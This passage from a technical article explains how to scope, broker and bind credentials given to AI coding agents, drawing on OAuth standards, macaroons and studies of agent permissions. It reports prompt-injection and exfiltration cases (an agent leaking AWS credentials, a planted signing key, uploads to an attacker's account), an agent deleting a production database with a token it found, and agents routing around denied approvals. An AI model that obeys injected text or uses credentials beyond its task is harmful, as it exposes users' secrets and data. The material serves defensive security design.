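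Some services offer only keys that last until someone revokes them. If such a service lets programs create and delete keys, a company can make a separate key for each task and delete it afterward. Leon points out that slow deletion undermines this method, because a company using Google API keys would have to assume that each key works for another 23 minutes after it is deleted. A key made for a five-minute task would then work for much longer after the task than during it. If a service doesn't let programs create and delete keys, the company can't give them a short lifetime and has to keep the permanent key somewhere the agent cannot read it.

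## Limiting what a credential permits and where it is accepted

A short credential lifetime gives little protection against an agent that can do its damage with one request. A credential's permission scope (the actions and resources it allows) and audience (the services that should accept it) limit every request, including the first.

An issuer can limit what a credential permits without limiting where it is accepted, and vice versa. The token that the PocketOS agent found worked only at Railway, but it allowed deleting production volumes. A read-only token, by contrast, might work at every service a company runs. The administrator credential that Hugging Face's clusters shared was too broad in both respects.

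### Scopes and resource indicators

Many services use OAuth, a standard framework in which an authorization server gives an application a token for limited access to someone's account. The application requests scopes, which are short strings such as `channels:read` or `admin:org`, and each service decides what its own scopes permit.

A scope string usually describes the kind of access but not where the application will use it, as Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig point out in *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (RFC 8707). The standard adds a `resource` parameter in which the application gives the address of the service where it will use the token. The authorization server should then record that service as the token's audience, and any other service that checks the audience will reject the token.

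A token with several scopes and several audiences permits every scope at every audience. If an application requests the scopes `calendar` and `contacts` for both a calendar service and an address book, it needs only two combinations of scope and service but requests all four. Each service that receives the token can also use it at the other one. Campbell and colleagues therefore encourage applications to request one audience per token.

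An audience limit protects against a dishonest or compromised service, but not against a thief who copies the token from the agent's machine, because the thief can present it to the service it was issued for. The application also can't be sure it got the limit it requested. IETF's *Resource Token Response Parameter* (2025), a draft from the body that publishes internet standards, notes that some servers ignore the parameter that requests the limit and issue an unrestricted token, and that RFC 8707 gives servers no way to tell the application what they did. A company can check by requesting a test token for one service and presenting it to another, which should refuse it.

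### Rich authorization requests

Scope strings are too coarse to express "push one branch to one repository". Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define a structured alternative, RFC 9396, for requests as specific as transferring 45 euros to a named merchant. For the failing test, the `authorization_details` part of a request might look like this:

```json
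[
  {
    "type": "https://codehost.example/repository-change",
    "locations": ["https://api.codehost.example"],
    "identifier": "example-company/billing",
    "actions": ["push", "open_pull_request"],
    "branch": "agent/fix-failing-test"
  }
]
```

The `type` determines which other fields the request may contain. `locations` limits where the token is accepted, while `identifier` and `actions` limit what it permits. The standard defines these as common fields, but the code host would have to define `branch` as an extension. The authorization server must reject a request with an unknown type or field, so a misspelled restriction causes an error rather than a broader token.

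The values in one object apply in every combination, much as scopes and audiences do. An object that lists "read" and "write" for both contacts and photos permits writing to the contacts, even if the application only needed to change photos. Using separate objects for contacts and photos avoids this.

This depends on the code host supporting such requests. RFC 9396 defines no metadata for describing a server's request types, so *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a way for applications to look up descriptions of them. RFC 9396 also has no general way to tell which of two requests is for less access, because the meaning of the fields depends on the service.

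Sometimes no single scope is the narrowest one that permits a task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines this problem in published lists of scopes. For example, a task might require access either to everything in one repository or to only the issues in all repositories. Neither permission includes the other, so somebody has to judge which is less dangerous. A program that picks scopes automatically needs a rule for these cases, such as giving each scope a risk score and choosing the lowest.

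### The example machine with narrower credentials

GitHub's fine-grained access tokens already provide some of this precision. The developer selects repositories and sets the level of access for each category, such as code, issues or pull requests. The table shows, for each of the four credentials on the example machine, the narrowest grant that still lets the agent open its pull request, assuming that the code host is GitHub.

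| Credential | Narrowest grant | Where it works | Damage still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository token | Write access to code and pull requests in one repository | GitHub | Harmful changes to any branch that the repository's rules don't protect |
| Cloud role | None; the company detaches it from the machine | Nowhere | None directly |
| Publishing key | None; the company removes it from the machine | Nowhere | None directly |
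| Model API key | Use of one model up to a spending limit, for the host process only | The model provider | Charges up to the limit if someone steals it |

The repository token still permits more than the task requires. Write access to code covers all of the repository's unprotected branches and lets the holder merge pull requests. The company therefore needs a repository rule that prevents anyone from changing the main branch without another person's approval. Interviewed in *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (Zorz, 2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of the consultancy KloudStax, recommends this kind of separation for agents that manage infrastructure. The agent may propose a change, but applying it requires a separate permission and the same review as a person's change.

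The table lists "none directly" because code in a pushed branch can reach credentials that are no longer on the agent's machine. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that permission to fix a failing test should not include write access to the build pipeline. On GitHub, the company can withhold the separate permission for changing workflow files, but an existing workflow may still run the agent's edited test on a runner that has the publishing key. The agent could push to a fork instead, since GitHub by default withholds secrets from pull requests from forks.

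### Attenuation and macaroons

Attenuation means narrowing a credential before passing it on. The holder of an ordinary OAuth token has to ask the authorization server for a narrower one. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone.

A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Someone without the key can't produce the right code, and can't work back from the code to the key. The host process could use a macaroon to give the agent a narrow repository token as follows:

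1. The code host picks a secret root key *K* and an identifier *id*, and computes *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*). It sends *id* and *s*₀ to the host process. This macaroon permits everything the developer can do.
2. The host process adds the caveat *c*₁, "repository is billing", and computes *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁).
3. It adds *c*₂, "operation is push or open pull request", and computes *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, *c*₂).
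4. It gives the agent *id*, *c*₁, *c*₂ and *s*₂, but not *s*₀ or *s*₁.

When the agent presents the macaroon, the code host uses *K* to recompute the chain and checks that the result equals *s*₂. It then checks that the request satisfies both caveats.

To remove *c*₂, the agent would need to present *s*₁, the signature of the macaroon without that caveat. But *s*₁ was the key used to compute *s*₂, and the agent can't recover an HMAC key from the output. Changing *c*₁ to name another repository would change every later signature, so the code host's check would fail. The agent can add a caveat, using *s*₂ as the next key, but this can't expand access because a request has to satisfy every caveat. Adding "repository is any", for example, would have no effect.

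This protection depends on keeping the earlier signatures away from the agent. If the host process saves the original macaroon in a login file that the agent can read, the agent can use it instead of the restricted one. A macaroon is also a bearer token, so anyone who steals it can use it for anything the caveats allow.

Caveats can also require fresh proof from another service. For example, the host process could add a caveat requiring an approval service to confirm that a person has approved the request, and that proof could expire within seconds. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) formally studied the security of these constructions. According to Birgisson and colleagues, it showed that third-party caveats need encryption that detects tampering.

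Macaroons have practical drawbacks. In the HMAC version, only a service with the root key can check the signature. Madden (2024) explains in a presentation that macaroons can carry OAuth's usual limits on scope, audience and expiry as caveats, but gives the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them.

### Permissions name operations, but tasks have purposes

These permissions, however precise, describe operations rather than their purpose. The developer asked the agent to make a failing test pass without breaking anything else, but permission to write to the repository allows sabotage as well as a correct fix.

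*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that runs a project's tests and gets output containing a hostile message that looks like a routine notice. The message tells the agent that a signing key has changed and to put the new value in a source file. The attacker chose that value and could use it to forge login tokens. The edit is in the same directory as the code the agent has to repair, and it involves no suspicious command or protected file.

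Narrowing the permission to one file would block this attack if the bug were in another file. But if the bug were in the permitted file, blocking the attack would require judging whether the new code is correct, which is a reviewer's job.

CapScope, by Bouras and colleagues, divides the work among several agents with different permissions. One agent edits source code. Another runs the tests but can't edit source code, so it can't carry out an edit prompted by hostile test output. Before any agent opens a project file, a model predicts which permissions the whole task will require from the developer's request and the names of the project's files. Each agent then gets a subset of those permissions, and the host process checks every tool call against that subset.

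The researchers tested this on five small Python repairs. They placed hostile instructions in five kinds of material, including documentation, source comments and test output, and ran every combination three times under four sets of permissions. All the runs used the model qwen3.5-flash and divided the work among agents in the same way.

| Permissions | Runs in which the attack succeeded | Successful repairs | Average time |
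|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope, with separate permissions for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions barely helped because the attackers requested ordinary project work. Limiting permissions to the task's predicted needs prevented less than a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, since the shared policy had to allow everything that any agent needed. Most of the improvement came from withholding the permission the attacker wanted from the agent that read the hostile text.

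However, the attacks all requested an action that the repair didn't need, so the experiment is weak evidence about an attacker who persuades the editing agent to make the repair itself harmful. CapScope also doesn't keep secrets from the agent. Its command rules allow search tools such as `grep` to read files outside the permitted directories, so an agent could find the GitHub login file. Bouras and colleagues recommend a separate sandbox to prevent this.

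### Who predicts what a task needs

To set per-task permissions, someone must predict which operations the task will involve, and users often don't know this even though they know the task's purpose. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies whether people without software backgrounds can set rules about everyday consequences, such as spending money or deleting things. Such rules are easier to write than lists of scopes, but the paper cites earlier research warning that a permission set in advance may not suit a later situation.

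*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) used AgentDojo, a benchmark of assistants for banking, travel, messaging and office work, to test policies written by developers, who know their agents' tools well. Its software checks each tool call and issues a short-lived permission for it. The software reduced the success rate of 949 attacks from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4, and from 45.6% to 5.1% with the older GPT-4o. When there was no attack, it lowered the share of tasks the agents completed by 7.2 percentage points with GPT-5.4 and 3.1 points with GPT-4o.

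The researchers also ran GPT-4o with Progent, a system in which the model generates the policy. Progent stopped about as many attacks as the developers' policy but blocked more legitimate work. When there was no attack, the agent completed 68.0% of tasks with Progent and 78.4% with the developers' policy. Progent often allowed only the values it had predicted from the request, so it blocked legitimate calls that used other values.

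This comparison favors the developers, because they wrote their policies after reading descriptions of the benchmark's tasks, whereas the developer of a general coding agent doesn't know what users will ask for. Besides limits on operations, the results rely on the software checking whether a sensitive value, such as the recipient of a payment, came from a trusted source, such as the user's request. That check is closer to checking an operation's purpose, but it is hard to apply to a code change, which the model writes itself after reading many untrusted files.

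*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measures how often models make errors when predicting which permissions a task requires. The study used 600 task descriptions from a fictional company, each labeled with which of 15 permissions it required. On 100 test tasks, a small model trained for this purpose granted at least one unnecessary permission in 23% of cases and withheld a necessary one in 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, granted too much in 42% of cases and too little in 11%.

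Noyan also compared these predictions with fixed limits for each department. The department limits removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted exposure created by granting every permission, and adding the trained model raised this to 84.4%. But the measure also counts the removal of permissions the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. At the settings that produced the 84.4%, 23% of tasks lacked a permission they needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should withhold a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and meet a standard for precision, and no setting met both requirements.

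Better models may not fix this, because some permissions are too broad to grant safely. In Noyan's tests, permission to read databases accounted for 34% of the weighted excess, since it covered both sensitive and harmless data. Noyan recommends dividing such permissions before improving the model further.

A policy engine, which is software that checks each request against rules, can apply the same rules to every task, so nobody has to predict what each task will need. However, the rules will suit some tasks badly. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 combinations of models and agent software on 89 tasks, with and without typical company restrictions on network access, file changes and administrator rights. Under the strictest rules, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Seven of the tasks became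 impossible, which may explain much of the smaller losses. By contrast, *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) reports that its engine matched the success rate of an unprotected agent, while a competing design reduced success by up to 34%.

Companies may not be able to rely on an agent to use only the permissions it needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) tested 11 agents in 544 scenarios and found that six of the agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. Hostile text makes this much worse. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), carefully written attacks on four models succeeded an average of 79% of the time when the agent planned its work first and 91% when it decided step by step.

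Training can improve an agent's choices. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports 99.27% task success after training an agent to avoid unnecessary access, but the researchers had selected the most stable of three training runs and suspected that their tasks lacked variety. An agent's restraint, like its resistance to injection, does not protect against hostile code.

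Any model that predicts permissions also needs a task description from a trusted source. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a manipulated prompt may produce a broader grant than the user intended. CapScope avoids this by predicting permissions from the developer's own request. In the GitHub workflows that Comment and Control attacked, part of the request was a stranger's issue or pull request, so a prediction based on it would be unsafe. Fixed, narrow permissions are better there because the workflow does the same kind of job every time.

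### Approval prompts as a fallback

When a prediction is too narrow, the agent can ask the user for another permission. Many agents ask much more often, for individual commands. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. That figure doesn't show how many users read the prompts, since most of the requests may have been reasonable.

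Reports of actual damage are more direct evidence that approval fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code is in that file run. Because the paper examined only reports of problems, these numbers can't show how often an approval leads to harm.

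*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, attributes some frequent approval to fatigue and pressure to finish work, so frequent approval isn't necessarily a sign of trust. It also notes that agents look for another way to proceed after a user denies a request, so a denial may block only one route. Experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often, according to research cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Some of them may have switched from approving each step to watching the work. Watching lets them stop an agent that is gradually going wrong, but not one that deletes a database with a single request.

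Prompts are more useful when they are rare and describe consequences. If a company used per-task permissions with Noyan's error rate, about one task in four would need at least one extra approval, far fewer than one for every command. The prompt could say that approval would let the agent read the company's stored data, instead of showing a line of code. But prompts won't alert the user when an agent already has a permission it doesn't need, because the agent has no reason to ask for it.

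## Letting an agent use a credential without reading it

Even a narrowly scoped token can leak if the agent can read it. But the agent doesn't have to read the token to do its work, because another program can attach the token to the agent's requests.

An agent can cause a secret to be used without holding it, meaning that it can get another program to act with the secret but can't copy the secret itself. For example, a coding agent with access to an SSH signing socket can request signatures made with a private key that it can't copy.

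The distinction between reading a credential and only being able to use it matters most after something goes wrong. Someone who has copied a bearer token can use it from anywhere until it expires or the owner revokes it. If they can use the token only through the program that holds it, that program can refuse each request, log it or stop responding altogether.

An agent that can read a key can be made to send it off the machine. *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic in which a researcher tricked an employee into running Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. The prompt included a step to read the AWS credentials file, encode its contents and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user, defenses that look for instructions from strangers had nothing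 unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have worked, such as blocking access to the file or the outgoing request.

The two main ways to separate use from possession are credential brokers and proof of possession.

### How a broker completes a request

Suppose the agent has fixed the failing test and wants to open its pull request, and a broker outside the agent's sandbox holds the repository token. The request could go as follows:

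1. The agent's command names a connection, such as "billing repository", and the action it wants, including the pull request's title and description.
2. The broker identifies the session that sent the request and checks that this session may use the connection.
3. It checks that the request is going to the code host, and that the company's policy allows this operation with this content.
4. It adds the token to the request, in memory that the agent's commands can't inspect.
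5. It forwards the request to the code host over an encrypted connection.
6. It removes any secrets from the reply and gives the rest to the agent.

The destination check is essential because without it, the agent could address the request to an attacker's server, and the broker would send the token there. Cleaning the reply matters because some services have debugging pages that repeat a request's headers, which would give the agent the token the broker just added.

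CapSeal, the design by Jin and colleagues, adds several checks to this sequence. The agent first asks for a narrow permission, such as sending POST requests to one path on one host. If the policy allows it, the broker returns a handle that works only in that session, for a limited time and number of calls. Every call carries a sequence number, a timestamp and a value the broker accepts only once, so nobody can replay a captured call. The broker also checks the request body against an approved format and rejects any authorization header the agent supplies.

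### Placeholders for existing tools

Most command-line tools look for a key in an environment variable or a file, so they can't name a connection instead. Several vendors therefore put a meaningless placeholder where the key would be. The tool sends the placeholder in its request, and an outbound proxy replaces it with the real key.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes this arrangement for the agents Anthropic hosts for customers. OpenAI does the same in its hosted sandboxes, and Schmid's *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* shows it for Google's Gemini agents. A placeholder also makes keys easier to replace. When an Anthropic customer updates a key in the vault, running sessions use the new one from their next request, so a long task doesn't have to stop.

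The proxy must decrypt the request to replace the placeholder with the real key. Normally a tool encrypts its traffic all the way to the service, so the proxy has to receive that encrypted connection itself and open a second one to the service. Claude Code's local sandbox offers such a proxy, but according to Anthropic, the user has to turn on decryption separately. Otherwise the placeholder reaches the service unchanged and the login fails, although the key stays secret.

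The proxy's settings determine where it sends the key. Anthropic's interface for managed agents has an "unrestricted" option, under which the proxy inserts the key in requests to any host that the network policy allows. The local sandbox does this by default if the user names no hosts for a key. A GitHub token could then reach a package registry that the agent has a good reason to contact but that should not receive the token. Naming one host for each key prevents this.

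The placeholder's position in the request also matters. If a proxy replaces the placeholder wherever it appears, an attacker could inject an instruction for the agent to post it as a public comment on GitHub, an approved host, and the proxy would insert the real token just before publication. Replacing the placeholder only in the field where the service expects a credential prevents this. That is harder when the credential belongs in the request body, a case for which Docker's *Credentials* describes an experimental option.

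### GitHub's and Anthropic's designs

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents inside the automated build system that Comment and Control attacked. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't. The agent runs in its own container, behind a firewall. A separate proxy holds the key for the language model, and a gateway holds the credentials for GitHub and other tools. Guan's attack on the Copilot agent read secrets from other processes on the runner, but here the secrets are in containers that the agent's commands can't inspect.

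The agent can read from GitHub through the gateway but can't write to it. If it wants to open a pull request, it records the request and finishes its work. GitHub's *Security Architecture* explains that a second AI agent, without write access, then looks for leaked secrets and malicious code. A separate job with write access opens the pull request only if the second agent approves. An ordinary broker acts while the agent is running and waiting for a reply, but GitHub's design delays the action until the agent has stopped, so the agent can't use the reply to plan another step.

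Files were harder to isolate than tokens, because coding agents need tools from all over the disk. GitHub lets the agent see the runner's disk, mostly read-only, and hides selected paths by covering them with empty directories. The agent could still read a credential file in a path that was overlooked.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a similar design for the company's managed agents. Anthropic first ran everything in one container, where the code Claude wrote ran beside the credentials. It now keeps the login tokens for outside tools in a vault. Claude calls a tool through a proxy, which uses a token for the session to find the right credential and contact the service. The host process doesn't receive the credential either.

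For Git, Anthropic uses the repository's token to clone the repository during setup and "wire it into the local git remote", so the agent can push without handling the token. Whether this is safe depends on how the remote is configured. Git can store a token in the remote's address, which a single command prints. If the address points to a proxy instead, the command reveals nothing useful.

Claude Code on the web, Anthropic's hosted coding agent, uses a proxy to let the agent use a GitHub token without reading it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how Git inside the sandbox logs in to the proxy with a credential made for that purpose. The proxy checks the credential and the branch, then attaches the real GitHub token. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, the agent can push only to the session's current branch, and its GitHub API requests reach only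 the repositories attached to the session. A script that reads `GITHUB_TOKEN` gets the string "proxy-injected" instead of the real token.

The branch limit is tighter than a fine-grained GitHub token allows. A broker can therefore impose a limit that the service doesn't offer.

But this protection covered only GitHub. In July 2026 the hosted version of Claude Code had no store for other secrets, and Anthropic told users not to put credentials in its environment variables, because any command can read them. A developer whose tests needed a database password had to ignore that advice or skip those tests. The protection also doesn't apply to a GitHub token that the user sets by hand, which goes into the sandbox unchanged.

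### Tests of brokers

On September 27, 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested their company's product, Corvic Security Vault. The agent's code names a connection, and the vault adds the secret to requests for that connection's host. The researchers ran fixed probes inside the product's sandbox, first with a connection to FRED, an economic database, and then with one to GitHub. They had decided beforehand what result each probe should have.

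A search of the sandbox's 20 environment variables, the process's environment file and 12 common file locations found no credentials. A request to GitHub still succeeded, although the code supplied no token. This result makes the others meaningful, because a sandbox with no network connection would also have leaked nothing. Three websites that repeat whatever a visitor sends received no credential. OpenAI's API rejected a request because it carried no credential, even while the GitHub connection was active, and the cloud metadata services didn't respond. All 16 probes had the expected security outcome.

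The connection to FRED failed because FRED requires its key in the web address, but the vault had stored it for use in a header. Nothing leaked, and the researchers scored security separately from whether connections worked, so this failure doesn't count against the 16. It does show that someone has to configure a broker correctly for each service's way of logging in.

The test shows that the vault kept its secrets in the obvious cases. It included no hostile text and no agent trying to get the key. Kenney and colleagues also didn't test what happens when an approved host redirects a request elsewhere, or when an attacker controls an approved host. They call the study a functional evaluation and suggest running an established prompt injection benchmark against the vault next.

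They also rated eight threats with and without the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale of 1 to 5. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, and the score for indirect prompt injection fell from 25 to 12. The score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. With whole-number ratings, 20 must be 4 × 5 and 15 must be 3 × 5, so this is probably a single step on one scale. The change is small because the vault hides the token but doesn't reduce its permissions. If a token can delete a database, the agent can still ask the vault to send the deletion request. These ratings are the researchers' opinions, but the reasoning behind this one is sound.

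CapSeal is a research design with a working prototype, published in April 2026. Its abstract describes only an evaluation plan, but Jin and colleagues report results in the paper. They compared CapSeal with two systems that gave the agent its secrets directly. The tests were scripted attempts to reveal a key or use it outside its permitted scope.

| Scripted attempt | Two systems with direct secrets | CapSeal |
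|---|---|---|
| Reveal an API key | Succeeded every time | Never succeeded |
| Reveal an SSH key | Never succeeded | Never succeeded |
| Use an API key beyond its scope | Never succeeded | Never succeeded |
| Use an SSH key beyond its scope | Never succeeded | Never succeeded |

CapSeal outperformed the alternatives only in the API key test. That result supports the claim that an agent can't reveal a key it never receives, which is close to true by design. The other attempts failed even against the systems with no broker, so they were too weak to show whether CapSeal's limits on use work. All three systems completed every legitimate request. In a separate speed test, CapSeal added about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request, which is negligible beside the seconds a model takes to respond.

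No one appears to have independently tested either system since. The most useful outside evidence comes from a flaw that a third party reported in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Cowork ran in a virtual machine, and a proxy allowed connections only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own API. The attack used a file with hidden instructions and the attacker's own API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, and Anthropic's API was an approved address.

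The user's own credentials had stayed outside the virtual machine, as intended, but the attacker supplied a different one. Anthropic's proxy now checks the credential as well as the destination, and rejects any API request that doesn't carry the virtual machine's own session token. CapSeal would guard against the same attack because it refuses authorization headers from the agent. Anthropic also notes that its standard isolation components held up and its custom proxy failed, which is a concern for agent brokers because most of them are also new, custom software.

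### Proof of possession

A broker protects a bearer token by keeping it away from the agent. With proof of possession, the agent may have the token, but the service also requires a signature from a private key.

RFC 9449, a 2023 internet standard, defines one version for OAuth called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). The program requesting a token creates a private and public key pair. It sends the public key to the authorization server in a signed message, and the server writes a SHA-256 hash of that key into the access token. The hash is a short fingerprint of the key, and nobody can feasibly find another key with the same hash.

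For every later request, the program signs a new proof. The proof for opening the pull request might contain:

```json
{
  "jti": "a value used only once",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://api.codehost.example/repos/example-company/billing/pulls",
  "iat": 1796461200,
  "ath": "hash of the access token"
}
```

`htm` and `htu` are the method and address of the request, and `iat` is the time of signing. The proof's header contains the public key. The code host verifies the signature with that key, hashes the key and compares the result with the hash in the token. It then checks that the method, address, time and token hash match the request. It can also reject a proof whose `jti` it has seen before.

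If the agent prints the token in a log, someone who finds it there can't make a new DPoP proof. Any old proof in the log works only for a single method and address, and soon expires. However, the signature doesn't cover the request body or the query part of the address, so a proof for opening a pull request works for any pull request in that repository, whether or not the change is a good one.

Mutual TLS, which RFC 8705 adapted for OAuth in 2020, ties the token to the encrypted connection instead. Ordinarily only the server proves its identity, but with mutual TLS the program also presents a certificate and signs data from the opening exchange with the matching private key. The access token contains a hash of the certificate, and the service accepts the token only over a connection that used that certificate. The program signs once per connection, and the signature does not cover later requests.

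Both methods fail if the agent can read the private key. If the company stores the key in a file beside the token, hostile code can copy both and sign any number of proofs from anywhere, so the token is no safer than a bearer token. For example, programs sign AWS requests with a secret key they never send, so someone who intercepts a request doesn't learn the key. But anyone who reads the key from the metadata service or a credentials file can sign their own requests.

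Hardware can keep the key from being copied. Many computers have a security chip that creates a private key and signs with it but never releases it. An intruder on the machine can still use the chip to sign. The chip usually receives only a short hash, so it can't distinguish a proof for reading a file from a proof for deleting one. An intruder could also create proofs with future dates and copy them off the machine for later use, a danger that RFC 9449 describes. To prevent this, the standard lets the service issue a fresh random value that each proof must include, so proofs can't be signed before the value exists.

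With such a chip and fresh values, an intruder who spends 48 hours on the machine gets about 48 hours of access, compared with up to 49 hours with one-hour bearer tokens. Like short lifetimes, proof of possession is therefore very effective against copies used elsewhere, though it does little to limit an intruder who stays on the machine.

| What happens | Readable bearer token | Proof of possession, readable key | Proof of possession, key in hardware | Broker |
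|---|---|---|---|---|
| The token turns up in an old log | Works until it expires or the owner revokes it | Useless without the key | Useless without the key | No token to find |
| An intruder copies every readable file and leaves | Works from anywhere | Works from anywhere | Only proofs signed in advance work | No token to copy |
| An intruder stays on the machine | Can use the token | Can use the token | Can request signatures | Can request whatever the policy allows |
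| The agent requests a harmful but permitted action | The service accepts it | The service accepts it | The service accepts it | The broker forwards it unless its policy is narrower |

A company can't adopt proof of possession by itself, because the service has to check the signatures. Protecting the four credentials on the example machine this way would require changes by the code host, the cloud provider, the package registry and the model provider. A broker works with the tokens that services already accept, which probably explains why agent vendors have concentrated on brokers. The two methods also work well together, because a broker that holds the private key can read the whole request before signing it.

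### Harmful requests that a broker forwards

An agent with no secrets can still do damage through the connections it has. GitHub gives the example of an agent that fills a repository with pointless issues and pull requests to overwhelm its maintainers. GitHub's workflows let the owner choose which kinds of changes the agent may make and how many, such as at most three pull requests per run. These limits would prevent an overwhelming number of issues and pull requests, but not a single bad change to the code. An AI agent also inspects each change and might catch a bad one, but it runs on the same kind of model and could make the same mistakes.

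A broker would have solved only part of the problem that led to the loss of PocketOS's database. Dodds (2026), in *Your engineers are handing private keys to AI agents*, explains that the company had created the Railway token to manage web domains, but that it permitted any operation. Dodds promotes a broker called Kody, which shows the agent only placeholders. If the token had been kept in such a broker, the agent wouldn't have found it in a stray file. But Dodds acknowledges that the token's excessive permissions are a separate problem. If the agent had been working on the company's domains through a brokered connection to Railway, a broker that checked only the destination would have forwarded the deletion request.

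A stricter broker could have refused the deletion, but only by reading the content of each request. Railway's API receives all operations at one web address, so the address alone doesn't distinguish a deletion from a change of domain. Somebody has to write and maintain rules for reading requests to every service. The provider can sometimes help with less work. Railway has since changed its API so that deleted data stays recoverable for 48 hours, which protects customers whether or not they use a broker.

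Anthropic argues that keeping tokens out of reach is better than narrowing them, because choosing a narrow permission involves guessing what Claude can't do with it, and Claude keeps getting more capable. This is a good argument against leaving a narrow token in the sandbox. But a company that adopts a broker still needs narrow permissions, because a more capable agent may find unexpected uses for the requests the broker accepts, just as it may for a token.

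A broker also has to determine which program is making a request. GitHub warns that its model proxy doesn't distinguish the agent from other code in the agent's container. If the agent installs a malicious package, the package can't steal the model API key, but it can send requests through the proxy at the project's expense. Session tokens and placeholders have the same limitation, because any program in the sandbox can read them. Keeping the secret outside the sandbox prevents its theft but still allows unauthorized use until the sandbox shuts down.

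### The broker as a target

Storing many keys in one place makes it a more valuable target. At Hugging Face, the intruding agents got 136 keys from a single read. Malicious packages can reach brokers too. Companies use LiteLLM as a gateway that holds their keys for several model providers, and Jin and colleagues list it among recent victims of supply-chain attacks.

A broker can still be easier to defend than the machines it replaces, because it doesn't run strangers' code or take instructions from a language model, but only if it is properly separated from the agent. On a developer's laptop, a broker running under the developer's account may keep its secrets in files that the agent's commands can open. CapSeal assumes that the operating system isolates the broker from the agent, and doesn't protect against anyone with administrator rights on the machine. GitHub similarly says that its guarantees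 may fail if an attacker breaks the firewall, the gateway or the container software.

In Claude Code's local sandbox, placeholders apply only to sandboxed shell commands, so Claude's built-in file tool may still be able to open the real file. When only part of a file is secret, the user supplies a pattern for finding that part. If the pattern matches nothing, Anthropic's software by default issues a warning and leaves the original file readable, so a small change in the file's format could expose the key. The user can choose to block the file instead.

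### Protocols that resist brokering

Replacing a placeholder works best when a tool sends its key in an ordinary web request, but many tools don't. According to Anthropic, plain SSH and most database drivers ignore the settings that direct traffic through its local proxy, so they can't connect from inside the sandbox.

Swapping in the real key doesn't work for signed requests, because the tool has already used the placeholder to calculate the signature. The proxy has to calculate a new one. Anthropic's proxy can do this for ordinary AWS requests but not for streaming uploads or presigned URLs, which are links that give anyone who has them temporary access to a stored file. Mutual TLS conflicts with a decrypting proxy for a similar reason. The tool's encrypted connection ends at the proxy, so the proxy would need its own private key and a certificate that the service accepts in place of the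 tool's.

Some tools also inspect a credential before using it. A program may refuse to start if its key isn't in the expected format, or it may need to read the server's name from a database connection string. Docker lets users choose a placeholder that matches that format, and Claude Code can hide only the secret part of a longer value.

For SSH, Jin and colleagues avoid the problem by having the broker run the remote command itself. The policy fixes the server, the user and the form of the command, and limits the length of the output. The broker also checks the server's key, in case someone has redirected the connection to another machine. The drawback is that existing scripts that open their own SSH connection have to change.

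When no broker fits, the remaining option is to give the agent a credential that is safe to expose. If the failing test on the example machine needs a database, the company can start a temporary one with invented data and a password that works nowhere else. The agent can read the password, and even publish it, without giving anyone access to the company's records.

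## Delegating a person's authority to an agent

A service that receives the developer's GitHub token treats the request as the developer's own, even if an agent sent it. This is impersonation, in which the agent acts with the developer's credential and the request identifies only the developer. Narrowing the token, shortening its lifetime or keeping it in a broker doesn't change that. With delegation, the agent acts for the developer under its own name, so the request identifies both of them.

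*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard from 2020, makes the same distinction between impersonation and delegation. It describes an impersonator as "indistinguishable" from the person within the rights a token grants, whereas a delegate keeps a separate identity and everyone involved understands that it represents someone else.

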